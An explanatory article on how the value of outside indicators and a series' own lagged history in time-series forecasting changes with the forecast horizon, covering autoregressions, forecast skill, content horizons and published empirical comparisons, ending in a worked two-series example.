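# Outside indicators and lagged history in time-series forecasting: how the forecast horizon changes their value

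## What do the two kinds of forecast use, and how are they compared?

A time series is a set of measurements of one thing taken at regular intervals, such as a country's unemployment rate every month or the height of a river every hour. A forecast can use only the series' own past values, called its lagged history, or it can add an outside indicator, which is any other series that might help predict the target, such as a consumer survey, an interest rate or the number of web searches for a symptom. Forecasts from history alone need no other data and are often hard to beat. How much an indicator improves on them depends a great deal on the horizon, h, which is the number of periods between the date a forecast is made and the date it is about. For example, a forecast of June's unemployment rate made using data through March has h = 3.

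### The two regressions

The standard history-only forecast is an autoregression (AR), a regression of a series on its own past values. The simplest one, the AR(1), looks back a single period:

yₜ₊₁ = c + φ·yₜ + εₜ₊₁

Here yₜ is this month's value and yₜ₊₁ next month's. The constant is c, the coefficient φ (phi) sets how much of this month's value carries over, and εₜ₊₁ is the shock, the part of next month's value that could not be predicted from the past. When φ lies between −1 and 1, the series is stationary, meaning it keeps returning to a long-run mean, which MathWorld gives as c/(1 − φ). Suppose an unemployment rate follows this equation with c = 1 and φ = 0.8. Its long-run mean is 1/(1 − 0.8), or 5 percent. If the rate is 7 percent today, the forecast for next month is 1 + 0.8 × 7 = 6.6 percent. The closer φ is to 1, the more slowly the series returns to its mean after a shock, which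 forecasters call persistence.

An AR(p) looks back p periods instead of one, with a coefficient for each:

yₜ₊₁ = c + φ₁·yₜ + φ₂·yₜ₋₁ + … + φₚ·yₜ₊₁₋ₚ + εₜ₊₁

To bring in an outside indicator x, the forecaster adds its current and past values to the same equation:

yₜ₊₁ = c + φ₁·yₜ + … + φₚ·yₜ₊₁₋ₚ + β₁·xₜ + … + βₘ·xₜ₊₁₋ₘ + εₜ₊₁

The number of lags of the indicator is m, and the β (beta) coefficients measure what each lag contributes once the target's own past is in the equation. The comparison is clean when the models differ only in whether they include the indicator. McDonald, Bien and colleagues (2021) compared models this way in *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?* Their history-only model predicted a region's COVID-19 case rate from the current rate and the rates 7 and 14 days earlier. Each of their other models added the same three lags of one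 indicator, such as the share of doctor visits for COVID-like symptoms. Any difference in accuracy then comes from the indicator or from the noise of estimating three more coefficients.

### Forecasting several steps ahead

Both equations stop at next month. There are two ways to go further.

An iterated forecast repeats the one-step model and feeds each forecast back in as if it were data. In the unemployment example, 7 percent today gives a forecast of 6.6 for next month, 1 + 0.8 × 6.6 = 6.28 for the month after, and about 5.5 after six months. The forecast moves towards the mean of 5, and beyond some point (the content horizon) it is no better than the mean itself. Green, Day and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Error Decomposition for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting*, derive the two-step forecast for a model with two lags, whose coefficients are b₁ and b₂. Applying the one-step model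 twice gives a weight of b₁² + b₂ on the current value and b₁b₂ on the one before.

A direct forecast skips the intermediate months. The forecaster fits a separate regression for each horizon, with yₜ₊ₕ on the left and the values available at date t on the right. For h = 6 in the same example, the estimated slope would be near 0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26, given enough data.

If the one-step model is right, the two methods give the same forecasts with enough data, but iteration makes better use of a limited sample. If the one-step model is wrong, say because it leaves out a lag that matters, iteration compounds the mistake, while a direct regression fits the weights that work best at its own horizon. Green and colleagues prove that, for linear models with two lags, some one-step model produces any given pair of two-step weights, so the direct equation is no more flexible than the iterated one. But fitting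 to one-step errors may not find that model.

Theory therefore leaves open the choice between direct and iterated forecasts. *A comparison of direct and iterated multistep AR methods* (Marcellino, Stock and Watson, 2006) compared them on 170 monthly US economic series from 1959 to 2002. Iterated forecasts were usually more accurate, and their advantage grew with the horizon. With twelve lags in both models, the direct method's mean squared error was on average 1 percent higher than the iterated method's at 3 months and 10 percent higher at 24 months. The exceptions were prices, wages and money, for which direct forecasts with four lags beat iterated ones with four lags by 13 percent at a 12-month horizon. That advantage vanished when both models had twelve lags, which suggests that four lags were too few.

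An iterated forecast that uses an indicator x needs another equation to predict x, because the second step requires next month's value, which is not yet available. A direct regression doesn't need this equation because it uses only values of x that are already available. Marcellino and colleagues also compared the two methods on 2,000 pairs of series, and direct forecasts were still less accurate at long horizons.

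### Scoring the forecasts

The usual score is the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared forecast errors. An MSE is hard to interpret on its own because it depends on the units of the series and how much it varies. Forecast skill, R²(h), corrects for this. It is one minus the ratio of the forecast's MSE at horizon h to the MSE of always forecasting the long-run mean. Skill is 1 for a perfect forecast, 0 for one as accurate as the long-run mean, and negative for one that is less accurate. The marginal gain is the extra skill at horizon h from adding an indicator to a history-only forecast.

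Here is an invented example with four test months, all at the same horizon, for a series whose long-run mean is 5.

| Month | Actual | Long-run mean | AR | AR plus indicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 5.5 | 6 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| MSE | | 2.50 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| R²(h) | | 0 | 0.675 | 0.775 |

The AR's errors are 1, −1, 0.5 and −1. Their squares average 0.8125, so the AR's skill is 1 − 0.8125/2.50 = 0.675. Adding the indicator raises the skill to 0.775, a marginal gain of 0.10.

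Most studies instead report the ratio of the two MSEs. In the table that ratio is 0.69, a 31 percent cut in MSE, while the gain in skill is 0.10. The gain in skill equals the percentage cut multiplied by the fraction the AR left unexplained (0.31 × 0.325 ≈ 0.10). A 10 percent cut in MSE therefore adds only 0.01 of skill at a short horizon where the AR's skill is 0.9, but 0.08 at a longer horizon where it has fallen to 0.2. Comparing horizons requires knowing which measure a study reports.

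### The reference forecast

A forecast's skill is measured relative to a baseline. In *Notes on forecasting with moving averages*, Nau describes two extremes among forecasts that use only a series' own history. One predicts the average of all past values. The other, which economists call "no change", predicts that the latest value will persist and ignores earlier ones. The average suits a series that keeps returning to its mean, while the last value suits one that wanders. The textbook chapter *Low-hanging fruit* notes that the last value is the optimal forecast for a random walk, a series in which every change is a new shock.

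For an AR(1) series with variance σ² and coefficient φ, the mean forecast has an MSE of σ² at every horizon, while the last-value forecast has an MSE of 2σ²(1 − φʰ) at horizon h. The last value is therefore better as long as φʰ is above one half, which holds up to three months ahead when φ = 0.8 and up to 34 months ahead when φ = 0.98.

Whether a no-change forecast is more accurate than an autoregression depends on the series. Stock and Watson's *A Comparison of Linear and Nonlinear Univariate Models* compared no-change forecasts with an AR(4) on 215 monthly US series. At a 12-month horizon, the no-change forecast's mean squared error was 21 percent higher than the AR's on the median series and nearly three times as high, or more, on the worst tenth. But the no-change forecast beat the AR on a quarter of the series. On those series, a forecaster who compared a model only with the long-run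 mean could report a high R²(h) even though repeating the latest value was more accurate.

Other fields use other reference forecasts. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 100 forecasting tasks, scores models against the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from the same point in the previous cycle (last December's value for this December), so its skill scores are not interchangeable with an R²(h).

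### Past-only indicators and known-ahead variables

The indicator x in the regressions above is a past-only indicator, meaning that the forecaster has its values only up to the forecast date, as with a survey of consumer confidence. A known-ahead variable, such as a public holiday or a planned price, has future values that are available when the forecast is made. For example, the textbook chapter *Forecasting with regression* forecasts quarterly beer production in Australia from a trend and the season, both of which are known years ahead.

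Meyer, Sole and colleagues (2026), in *$t_0$*, ran one pretrained forecasting model on the *fev-bench* tasks with and without the extra variables. Known-ahead variables raised its skill score by 6.3 percentage points on the tasks that had them, while the rise was 2.7 points on tasks with only past-only indicators. The tasks differ, so this is not a controlled comparison of the two kinds of variable. Still, the direction is what one would expect, since next week's promotion directly affects next week's sales, whereas last week's survey helps predict them only if changes in the survey tend to come before changes in sales.

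In *Foundations without Fundamentals*, Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) forecast the flow of the Delaware River up to 14 hours ahead using a second gauge about 100 miles away. The second gauge is a leading indicator because changes show up there roughly 14 hours earlier. It is past-only, but its past readings already cover the water that will arrive during the forecast period. Adding the gauge cut the error of a small linear model by 24 percent, but cut the error of Chronos-2, a large pretrained model, by only 6 percent. Ghoroghchian and colleagues take this as a sign that such models neglect leading indicators. They have other evidence for that, but the river result is weaker support than it looks. Chronos-2 was much more accurate using history alone, and with the gauge the two models had almost the same error (6.69 against 6.74 on a scaled measure). The marginal gain from an indicator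 depends on the history-only forecast it starts from, and a weak forecast makes the indicator look more useful.

### Granger's criterion

Judging an indicator by what it adds to the target's own past is an old idea. Granger (1969), in *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods*, proposed that one series causes another if its past values reduce the error variance of the best one-step forecast of the second, when that forecast already uses the second's own past and all other relevant information. In the regression above, if only the two series are considered, this means that at least one β is not zero and, ignoring estimation noise, that the marginal gain at h = 1 is positive. It does not determine the gain at longer horizons.

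An indicator can be correlated with the target, and even with its future values, without meeting this standard. For example, a noisy copy of the current unemployment rate might have a correlation of 0.95 with that rate. If unemployment follows an AR(1) with φ = 0.9, the copy's correlation with next month's rate is 0.95 × 0.9 ≈ 0.86. It would look like a strong predictor on a chart, but its β is exactly zero because the regression already includes the current rate and the copy adds only noise.

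Granger also warned that the answer depends on which series are in the comparison. If some third series drives both the indicator and the target, leaving it out can make the indicator look like a cause. This matters less to a forecaster than to an economist who wants to know what would happen if somebody changed the indicator, because the indicator is still useful for forecasting, at least while it keeps tracking the third series.

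### Testing on dates the model has not seen

Ashley, Granger and Schmalensee (1980), in a study of advertising and consumption, argued that out-of-sample forecasting performance, measured on dates not used to fit the model, gives the best information on whether the β terms help. Fit to the original data cannot show this, because adding a variable to a least-squares regression never worsens the fit, even if the variable is a column of random numbers. In a typical out-of-sample test, the forecaster picks a past date, fits the model on data up to then, forecasts, moves forward a month and repeats. For their forecasts of January to December 1985, for instance, Marcellino and colleagues estimated their models and chose the number of lags using data only up to December 1984. Direct forecasts are at a disadvantage here, because a 12-month direct regression fitted in December 1984 can use 1984 data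 only as outcomes. The outcomes needed to pair with 1984's predictor values fall in 1985.

A fair test also needs vintage data, meaning data as they stood on the forecast date, before later revisions. McDonald and colleagues used vintage data wherever they could. For a forecast dated 28 September 2020, they trained on what their database would have returned on that day. Insurance claims data arrived three to five days late, and more claims were added for weeks. Case counts arrived after one day but were revised erratically. Around Charlotte, North Carolina, the published figures showed a spike until a correction on 19 October removed it and changed the earlier data too. A model tested on the corrected series would have had information that no forecaster had at the time. The one exception was the indicator based on Google searches for loss of smell or taste. Google began publishing it only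 in September 2020, and at least a week late, so McDonald and colleagues used its final values as though they had been available immediately. This gives the indicator an advantage it would not have had in practice.

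## How fast does a series' own history lose its value?

An autoregression's skill falls towards zero as the horizon lengthens. How fast it falls depends mainly on the persistence of the series, and for an AR(1) on φ alone.

### The decay formula

Let μ stand for the long-run mean. Applying the AR(1) equation h times in a row gives

yₜ₊ₕ − μ = φʰ(yₜ − μ) + εₜ₊ₕ + φ·εₜ₊ₕ₋₁ + … + φʰ⁻¹·εₜ₊₁

The forecaster knows the first term on the right at date t, and that term is the forecast. The rest are shocks that have not happened yet, so together they make up the forecast error. If every shock has variance v and the shocks are unrelated to one another, the error has variance v(1 + φ² + φ⁴ + … + φ²ʰ⁻²), which equals v(1 − φ²ʰ)/(1 − φ²). The mean forecast has an MSE equal to the variance of the series, v/(1 − φ²). Dividing the first by the second leaves 1 − φ²ʰ, and therefore

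R²(h) = φ²ʰ

For the unemployment rate with φ = 0.8, this means a skill of 0.64 next month and 0.07 in six months' time.

| φ | h = 1 | h = 3 | h = 6 | h = 12 | h = 24 | First horizon with skill below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 15 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.09 | 30 |
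| 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 75 |

The last column is close to 1.5/(1 − φ), so small differences in φ have a large effect on it when φ is near 1. Series with φ = 0.95 and φ = 0.98 have almost the same skill one month ahead, but the first keeps a skill of at least 5 percent for about two and a half years and the second for about six. Forecasters often can't distinguish the two values of φ from the data. With ten years of monthly observations, the standard error of an estimated φ near 0.95 is about 0.03, as large as the difference between them.

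### Other stationary series

The same reasoning covers stationary series in general. Apart from any perfectly regular cycle, a stationary series equals its mean plus a weighted sum of current and past shocks, with weight 1 on the current shock, ψ₁ on the one before, ψ₂ on the one before that, and so on. An h-step forecast misses the h most recent shocks and keeps the rest, so the best linear forecast from the series' own past has skill

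R²(h) = (ψₕ² + ψₕ₊₁² + …) / (1 + ψ₁² + ψ₂² + …)

For an AR(1), the weights are φ, φ², φ³ and so on, so skill is again φ²ʰ. A longer horizon only removes terms from the numerator, so skill never rises with h.

The shape of the decline can differ a lot between series, though. In a moving-average model with one lag, a shock affects only the current period and the next. *How far can we forecast?* (Breitung and Knüppel, 2018) uses such a model for the quarterly change in US inflation, with a weight of −0.66 on the previous shock. The best forecast from the series' own past has a skill of 0.30 one quarter ahead and exactly zero two quarters ahead. By contrast, when a series combines a slow-moving component with a lot of monthly noise, forecasts from its own past lose much of their skill in the first month and keep the rest for years.

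### Why the mean is a bad yardstick for a random walk

A random walk is an AR(1) with φ = 1, so the formula would give it a perfect score at every horizon, even though nobody can predict its changes. The formula fails here because a random walk has no long-run mean to return to and its variance grows without limit.

Someone who ignores this and uses the sample mean will get a skill value that depends on the length of the sample. Suppose the monthly shocks have a variance of 1. Over n months, the average squared distance of a random walk from its own sample mean is about n/6, while the no-change forecast, which repeats the latest value, has an MSE of h at a horizon of h months. At 12 months, the same forecast therefore has an apparent skill of about 0.40 with ten years of data and 0.88 with fifty.

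Breitung and Knüppel's remedy is to assess forecasts of the changes in such a series, because the changes are stationary. They also describe a measure of predictability by Diebold and Kilian (2001) that does not use the long-run mean. It is one minus the ratio of the expected loss at horizon h to the expected loss at a longer horizon k, and the loss need not be the squared error. If the series is stationary, the loss is the squared error and k is very large, the measure equals R²(h). For a random walk with squared-error loss it equals 1 − h/k, which is 0.75 when h is 12 months and k is 48. That value is sensible, but it only compares the near future with the more distant future and does not mean that anyone can forecast the changes.

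### The content function

With a known φ, an AR(1) forecast would beat the mean at every horizon, even if only slightly, because φ²ʰ never reaches zero. But forecasters have to estimate φ, and past some horizon the estimation error outweighs the remaining skill. John Galbraith's *Content Horizons for Forecasts of Economic Time Series* defines a content function, which is R²(h) after accounting for parameter estimation error, and a content horizon, beyond which that function is zero or negative.

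His formula covers autoregressions with any number of lags. In the simplest case, an AR(1) with a known mean and T observations, it reduces to

C(h) ≈ φ²ʰ − h²·φ²ʰ⁻²·(1 − φ²)/T

The first term is the skill from the table, and the second is the skill lost by estimating φ. The squared error in the estimate of φ averages about (1 − φ²)/T, and raising the estimate to the power h multiplies the error by roughly h·φʰ⁻¹. With φ = 0.9 and ten years of monthly data, skill first falls below 5 percent at 13 months, compared with 15 if φ were known, and the forecast becomes less accurate than the series mean at 23 months. The horizon at which C(h) reaches zero grows with the square root of T, so doubling that horizon takes four times as much data.

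The penalty from estimation error is easiest to see when persistence is low. Breitung and Knüppel simulated an AR(1) with a coefficient of 0.42, the value they estimated for quarterly US GDP growth. In theory, its skill is 0.18 one quarter ahead and 0.03 two quarters ahead. They estimated the model on an initial 100 quarters, kept updating it, and scored 50 forecasts. Its MSE was 12 percent below the variance of the outcomes at one quarter and 3 percent above it at two. This benchmark is a little too strong because it uses the average of the outcomes being forecast, which nobody has in advance. Even so, estimation error can eliminate a skill as small as 0.03.

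### Content horizons in US and Canadian data

Galbraith and Tkacz (2007), in *How Far Can Forecasting Models Forecast?*, estimated content horizons for 19 US and Canadian series with data from 1969 to early 2004. Their history-only model was an AR with up to eight lags for monthly data or four for quarterly data. They compared it with diffusion-index models, which forecast from a few common factors (weighted averages that capture most of the shared movement in a large set of series). Each model used at most four factors, drawn from 91 to 229 series depending on the country and the frequency. They also tried models with both factors and lags, and simple averages of the AR and diffusion-index forecasts. They fitted the models on the first half of the sample and tested them on the second half.

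For each series they report two horizons, one from Galbraith's formula applied to an AR model and the other from the out-of-sample test, for whichever model's content lasted longest. The table gives the last horizon at which content was still at least 5 percent. They looked no further than 36 months or 16 quarters, and a plus sign means that content was still at least 5 percent at that limit.

| Series | AR, by formula | Best model, out of sample |
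|---|---|---|
| **Monthly data (months)** | | |
| Inflation over 1 month, US and Canada | 36+ | 36+ |
| Inflation over 12 months, US and Canada | 36+ | 36+ |
| 3-month real interest rate, US | 13 | 28 |
| 3-month real interest rate, Canada | 36+ | 36+ |
| Growth in industrial production, US | 1 | 1 |
| Growth in real disposable income, US | 0 | 0 |
| **Quarterly data (quarters)** | | |
| Growth in real GDP, US and Canada | 1 | 1 |
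| Trade balance as a share of GDP, US and Canada | 16+ | 16+ |
| Government balance as a share of GDP, US | 16+ | 16+ |
| Government balance as a share of GDP, Canada | 8 | 7 |
| Current account as a share of GDP, Canada | 9 | 14 |
| Growth in real disposable income, Canada | 3 | 16+ |

Output growth is hard to forecast beyond the shortest horizon with any of the methods. Out-of-sample forecasts of US GDP growth miss a 10 percent threshold for forecast content even one quarter ahead. By contrast, forecasts of inflation, real interest rates and the trade balance still have measurable content at the longest horizon tested.

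For the persistent monthly series, Galbraith and Tkacz put the standard error of their formula's content estimate at 0.01 to 0.03 one month ahead but 0.15 to 0.20 at 36 months, so an estimate of 0.10 at three years is compatible with no skill. For the growth series, the standard errors shrink to almost nothing at long horizons, because when φ is near zero its exact value hardly matters. The finding that GDP growth has a short content horizon is therefore firmer than the finding that inflation has a long one.

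Forecasters have not adjusted how far ahead they forecast to reflect these differences. Galbraith and Tkacz collected about eighty published forecasting studies and noted the longest horizon in each. The median was eight quarters for US GDP and 36 months for US industrial production, far beyond the horizons at which Galbraith and Tkacz's own models improved on a forecast of the mean. By comparison, weather forecasters usually limit public daily temperature forecasts to about seven days ahead.

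### Quarterly growth against year-on-year growth

A variable's content horizon depends on how it is measured. Breitung and Knüppel note that Galbraith and Tkacz found forecasts of quarter-on-quarter GDP growth barely informative beyond one quarter, but forecasts of year-on-year growth informative for about four quarters.

Most of this difference is arithmetic. Year-on-year growth is roughly the sum of four quarterly growth rates. Suppose quarterly growth were pure noise, so that nobody could forecast it. One quarter ahead, three of the four quarters in the year-on-year figure have already happened, so the forecast has a skill of 0.75. Skill falls to 0.50 at two quarters, 0.25 at three and zero at four. All of it comes from quarters that have already happened. Similarly, when a 12-month inflation rate is forecast six months ahead, half of the months it covers are already known.

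Overlap only partly explains why past inflation helps forecast future inflation. Galbraith and Tkacz found less forecast content for one-month inflation than for 12-month inflation at every horizon, but some remained at 36 months, long after the overlap ends. A slow component hidden by monthly noise would produce this pattern.

Other transformations can extend how far ahead a series can be forecast. Breitung and Knüppel cite work by Isiklar and Lahiri that put the limit for annual GDP growth at six quarters, and Diebold and Kilian reported even longer horizons for GDP measured as a deviation from its trend. These results concern different quantities, so skill in forecasting year-on-year growth doesn't imply skill in forecasting next quarter's growth.

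### When the mean itself moves

The long horizon for inflation may partly be an illusion, because a series whose mean shifts once or twice can look very persistent even if it has no persistence between the shifts.

If an inflation rate fluctuates at random around 8 percent for twenty years and then around 2 percent for another twenty, with a standard deviation of 2 points throughout, its average over the whole period is 5. Nearly every month in the first half is above 5 and nearly every month in the second half is below it, so this month's deviation from 5 is a good guide to the deviation next month or three years from now. The autocorrelation is about 0.69 (the shift contributes 9 of the total variance of 13) at every lag that is short compared with the twenty years. A forecaster who predicts 2 percent in the second half will also have a skill score of 0.69 against the long-run mean of 5,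 at any horizon. But within each half, the history of the series has no predictive value beyond the current average, and it could not have been used to predict the shift.

Galbraith and Tkacz acknowledge that their horizons may exaggerate the true ones if the mean of inflation changed between 1969 and 2004. This is a serious possibility, because US inflation was in double digits in 1974 and again around 1980, but mostly between 1 and 4 percent from the early 1990s to 2004.

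### Testing whether a forecast still has content

An estimated horizon of 14 quarters could be due to chance in the sample. Breitung and Knüppel developed two statistical tests to check for this. Both start by assuming that the forecast's MSE at horizon h is no smaller than the variance of the target. The forecaster tests horizons in order, from the shortest, and stops at the first one where the test does not reject this assumption. The content horizon is the last horizon where the test rejected it.

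The first test compares squared errors directly. The standard test of this kind, by Diebold and Mariano, works badly here because a sensible forecast beyond the content horizon almost equals the mean. The difference between the two sets of errors and the estimated uncertainty of that difference therefore both shrink towards zero, and the usual critical values no longer apply. Breitung and Knüppel rescale the statistic and derive the right critical values.

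The second test regresses the outcomes on the forecasts and checks for a positive slope, which means that outcomes tended to be higher when forecasts were higher, regardless of the size of the errors. A forecast that is always half a point too high can pass this test because a constant bias doesn't affect the slope, but it may fail the first.

In simulations with 50 forecasts of a series that was predictable only one period ahead, the standard test detected the predictability in 12 percent of runs, the rescaled test in 71 percent and the regression test in 61 percent. At horizons where the series was not predictable, the rescaled test falsely detected predictability in 12 to 13 percent of runs, instead of the intended 5 percent, while the regression test did so in 3 to 4 percent. The regression test is therefore safer in small samples.

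Breitung and Knüppel applied both to forecasts from Consensus Economics, a firm that polls professional forecasters every quarter. They used the average forecast for each of the G7 countries and the euro area, up to six quarters ahead, from 1996 to 2016. These forecasters can use any data they like and their own judgement, so the results reflect much more than lagged history. The median content horizon across countries was about two quarters for quarterly GDP growth (1.5 by the first test and 2 by the second), two quarters for changes in short-term interest rates, and three quarters for year-on-year inflation. For consumption growth, the two tests gave half a quarter and three quarters. Breitung and Knüppel conclude that forecasts of the main macroeconomic variables are barely informative beyond two to four quarters.

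The three-quarter horizon for inflation is weaker evidence of foresight than it looks. A year-on-year rate three quarters ahead still includes the current quarter's price changes, and the forecasters already knew something about those when they answered. This overlap would produce a three-quarter horizon even if the forecasters had no insight into later quarters.

Breitung and Knüppel found one exception when they put back the periods around large changes in value-added tax in Japan and the United Kingdom, which they had left out. With those periods included, forecasts of consumption growth in both countries and of Japanese inflation became informative for at least six quarters ahead. Governments usually announce such tax changes well in advance, so the tax rate is a known-ahead variable.

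The tests can also miss weak skill. In the simulated AR(1) with a coefficient of 0.42, skill never reaches exactly zero, yet with 100 forecasts both tests most often gave a content horizon of one quarter. The skill they missed was 0.03 or less, which matters little in practice. But the results also depend on the forecasts tested, and a better method might have skill at longer horizons.

### Do many outside series extend the horizon?

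The professional forecasters' results suggest that more information doesn't extend the useful forecast horizon by much. *Forecasting Some Low-Predictability Time Series Using Diffusion Indices* (Brisson, Campbell and Galbraith, 2003) compares diffusion-index models with several alternatives, including OECD forecasts, for growth in real output and real investment, which are particularly hard to forecast. The diffusion indices improved accuracy at short horizons but did not extend the maximum horizon at which the forecasts had any value.

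Galbraith and Tkacz's table shows the same for GDP growth, where adding factors drawn from more than 200 other series left the horizon at one quarter, the same as the AR's. For the Canadian current account and the US real interest rate, however, the best model's horizon was longer than the AR formula's by several quarters or more than a year. Some of this difference may be noise, because Galbraith and Tkacz picked the best of several models after seeing the results, and content can cross a 5 percent threshold more than once. For the US real interest rate, the same out-of-sample results give a horizon of 4 months at a 10 percent threshold and 28 months at 5 percent, which is weak evidence of long-range skill.

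### Do better models get more out of the same history?

A model more flexible than an AR might capture patterns in a series' past that the AR misses. Stock and Watson tested this in the late 1990s on the 215 US series already mentioned. Their 49 methods used only each series' own past values, a constant and sometimes a time trend. Some were autoregressions, and others were neural networks or models whose coefficients shift with the state of the series.

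One month ahead, the best method was one of the neural networks for 40 percent of the series, though typically by a tiny margin. On the median series, the top-ranked network matched the benchmark AR(4) at one month, but its MSE was 5 percent higher at six months and 9 percent higher at twelve.

Two simpler changes helped more at long horizons than a flexible functional form did. The first was to test whether a series behaves like a random walk and, if so, to forecast its changes instead of its level. Combined with an automatic choice of lags, this cut the AR's MSE at 12 months by 6 percent on the median series and by two thirds on the best 2 percent of series. The second was to average the forecasts of all 49 methods, which cut the MSE by 4 percent at one month, 8 percent at six and 11 percent at twelve.

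Today's flexible models are much larger, and they learn from millions of series before they see the one to be forecast. Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2026), in *MACROCAST*, compared several of them with standard econometric models on 123 monthly US series. They used vintage data, with forecasts made from August 1999 to December 2024, and scored each forecast against the figure published about six months after the target date. The table gives each model's MSE relative to an AR(1) on the median series. (They report ratios of root mean squared errors, squared here.)

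| Model | What it draws on | 1 month | 3 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR(1) | The series' latest value | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Bayesian vector autoregression | Six lags of every series in the panel | 0.98 | 1.03 | 1.06 |
| Factor model | The series' own lags and up to eight common factors | 0.96 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Chronos-2 | Large-scale pretraining, with no tuning on US macroeconomic data | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
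| Moirai2-Small | Large-scale pretraining, with no tuning on US macroeconomic data | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| MACROCAST | Simulated series, plus monthly tuning on data simulated from the current vintage of the panel | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Carriero and colleagues trained MACROCAST, a small model with about a million parameters, on about ten million artificial series so that it could not have memorised any real outcome. For each month of the test, they then tuned it on data simulated from econometric models of the whole panel as it stood that month. Other series therefore influence its forecasts, so its gains over the AR(1) do not come from lagged history alone.

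Those gains are real but small, and they shrink as the horizon grows. A 6 percent cut in MSE one month ahead becomes 1 percent at twelve months. For a growth series whose AR(1) forecast is already close to the mean by then, a 1 percent cut in MSE adds at most about 0.01 of skill. The gains also vary by period. For the jobs and interest-rate series, they were largest around the 2008–2009 financial crisis, and the AR(1) was hard to beat in calm expansions.

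Some series differ widely from the average. For total employment, MACROCAST's MSE was 44 percent below the AR(1)'s at one month and still 19 percent below at twelve, though an autoregression with more lags might have captured part of this gain. Housing is the only group where the advantage over the AR(1) grew with the horizon. Chronos-2 cut the MSE for the median housing series by 22 percent at one month and 42 percent at twelve, though Carriero and colleagues caution that its broader training data may account for some of its lead. They forecast housing starts and building permits as levels, but converted most of the other series to monthly changes. These levels return to normal slowly, and a single coefficient describes that return poorly, so a better model can still improve on the AR(1) a year ahead.

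## At which horizons can an outside indicator add anything?

An indicator improves a forecast at horizon h only if its latest values help predict the target h periods ahead beyond what the target's own past can do. Some indicators help only one period ahead, while others help a little at first, more after a few periods, and then less and less. The pattern depends on how far the indicator leads the target and how persistent the two series are.

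### Lead time alone

In the simplest case, which Breitung and Knüppel use as an example, the target depends on last period's value of the indicator and on a shock:

yₜ₊₁ = α + β·xₜ + eₜ₊₁

Both x and e are white noise, so their values in one period are unrelated to their values in any other. At h = 1 the forecaster already has xₜ, and the forecast is α + β·xₜ. At h = 2 the forecaster would need xₜ₊₁, which nobody can predict, so the best forecast is the mean of y. The content horizon is therefore one period. The target's own history doesn't help at any horizon, because y is also white noise.

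If the indicator leads by k periods instead of one, it helps equally at every horizon up to k and not at all after that. For example, if β = 1 and x and e have the same variance, skill is 0.5 at horizons 1 to k and zero after that.

The upstream gauge on the Delaware River, which leads the downstream gauge by about 14 hours, is close to this case. A forecast 20 hours ahead would need the upstream reading from six hours in the future. Unlike white noise, a river's flow usually changes slowly, so the current reading is a reasonable guess at that later one. The gain from the upstream gauge therefore shrinks gradually at horizons beyond 14 hours instead of vanishing.

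### The general case with two series

Most indicators and targets have some persistence. The smallest model that allows for this is

yₜ₊₁ = φ·yₜ + β·xₜ + eₜ₊₁

xₜ₊₁ = ρ·xₜ + uₜ₊₁

Both series are measured as deviations from their means. The coefficient φ sets the persistence of the target, and ρ (rho) sets the persistence of the indicator. The shocks e and u have variances σₑ² and σᵤ² and are independent of each other and over time.

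Using the equations twice gives the target two periods ahead:

yₜ₊₂ = φ²·yₜ + β(φ + ρ)·xₜ + shocks

The indicator's current value reaches yₜ₊₂ by two routes. It raises yₜ₊₁, and a fraction φ of that increase carries over. A fraction ρ of it also survives in xₜ₊₁, which then affects the target again. After h periods there are h such routes, and the total weight on xₜ is

g(h) = β(φʰ⁻¹ + φʰ⁻²ρ + … + ρʰ⁻¹) = β(ρʰ − φʰ)/(ρ − φ)

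When the two persistences are equal, the sum is β·h·φʰ⁻¹.

A forecaster who has both series predicts φʰ·yₜ + g(h)·xₜ. Someone who has only the history of y can't see xₜ but can estimate it, because earlier values of x affected y. If the target has been higher for several months than its own past would explain, x has probably been high. The best history-only forecast is the same formula with this estimate in place of xₜ. The two forecasts therefore differ by g(h) times the error in the estimate. If P is the variance of that error, adding the indicator reduces the MSE by

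g(h)²·P

Dividing this by the variance of y gives the marginal gain in skill.

To find P, consider what the forecaster learns each month. The new value yₜ₊₁ reveals yₜ₊₁ − φ·yₜ, which equals β·xₜ + eₜ₊₁ and is therefore a noisy reading of xₜ. Combining this reading with the previous estimate cuts the error variance from P to Pσₑ²/(β²P + σₑ²). Then x moves on by a month, which multiplies the remaining variance by ρ² and adds σᵤ² for the new shock. After many months the variance settles at the value where these steps balance:

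P = ρ²·Pσₑ²/(β²P + σₑ²) + σᵤ²

Engineers know this calculation as the steady state of the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a hidden quantity through noisy readings.

### A slow indicator and a fast target

With φ = 0.5, ρ = 0.9, β = 0.5, σₑ² = 1 and σᵤ² = 0.19, the indicator has a variance of 0.19/(1 − 0.81) = 1, and the target has a variance of 2.21. The equation for P reduces to P² + 0.57P − 0.76 = 0, whose positive root is about 0.63. The target's history therefore explains about 37 percent of the variance of x, and only the indicator can explain the other 63 percent.

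| h (months) | g(h) | Skill, history alone | Skill with the indicator | Marginal gain | Cut in MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.07 | 14% |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.14 | 19% |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 20% |
| 6 | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 13% |
| 12 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 4% |

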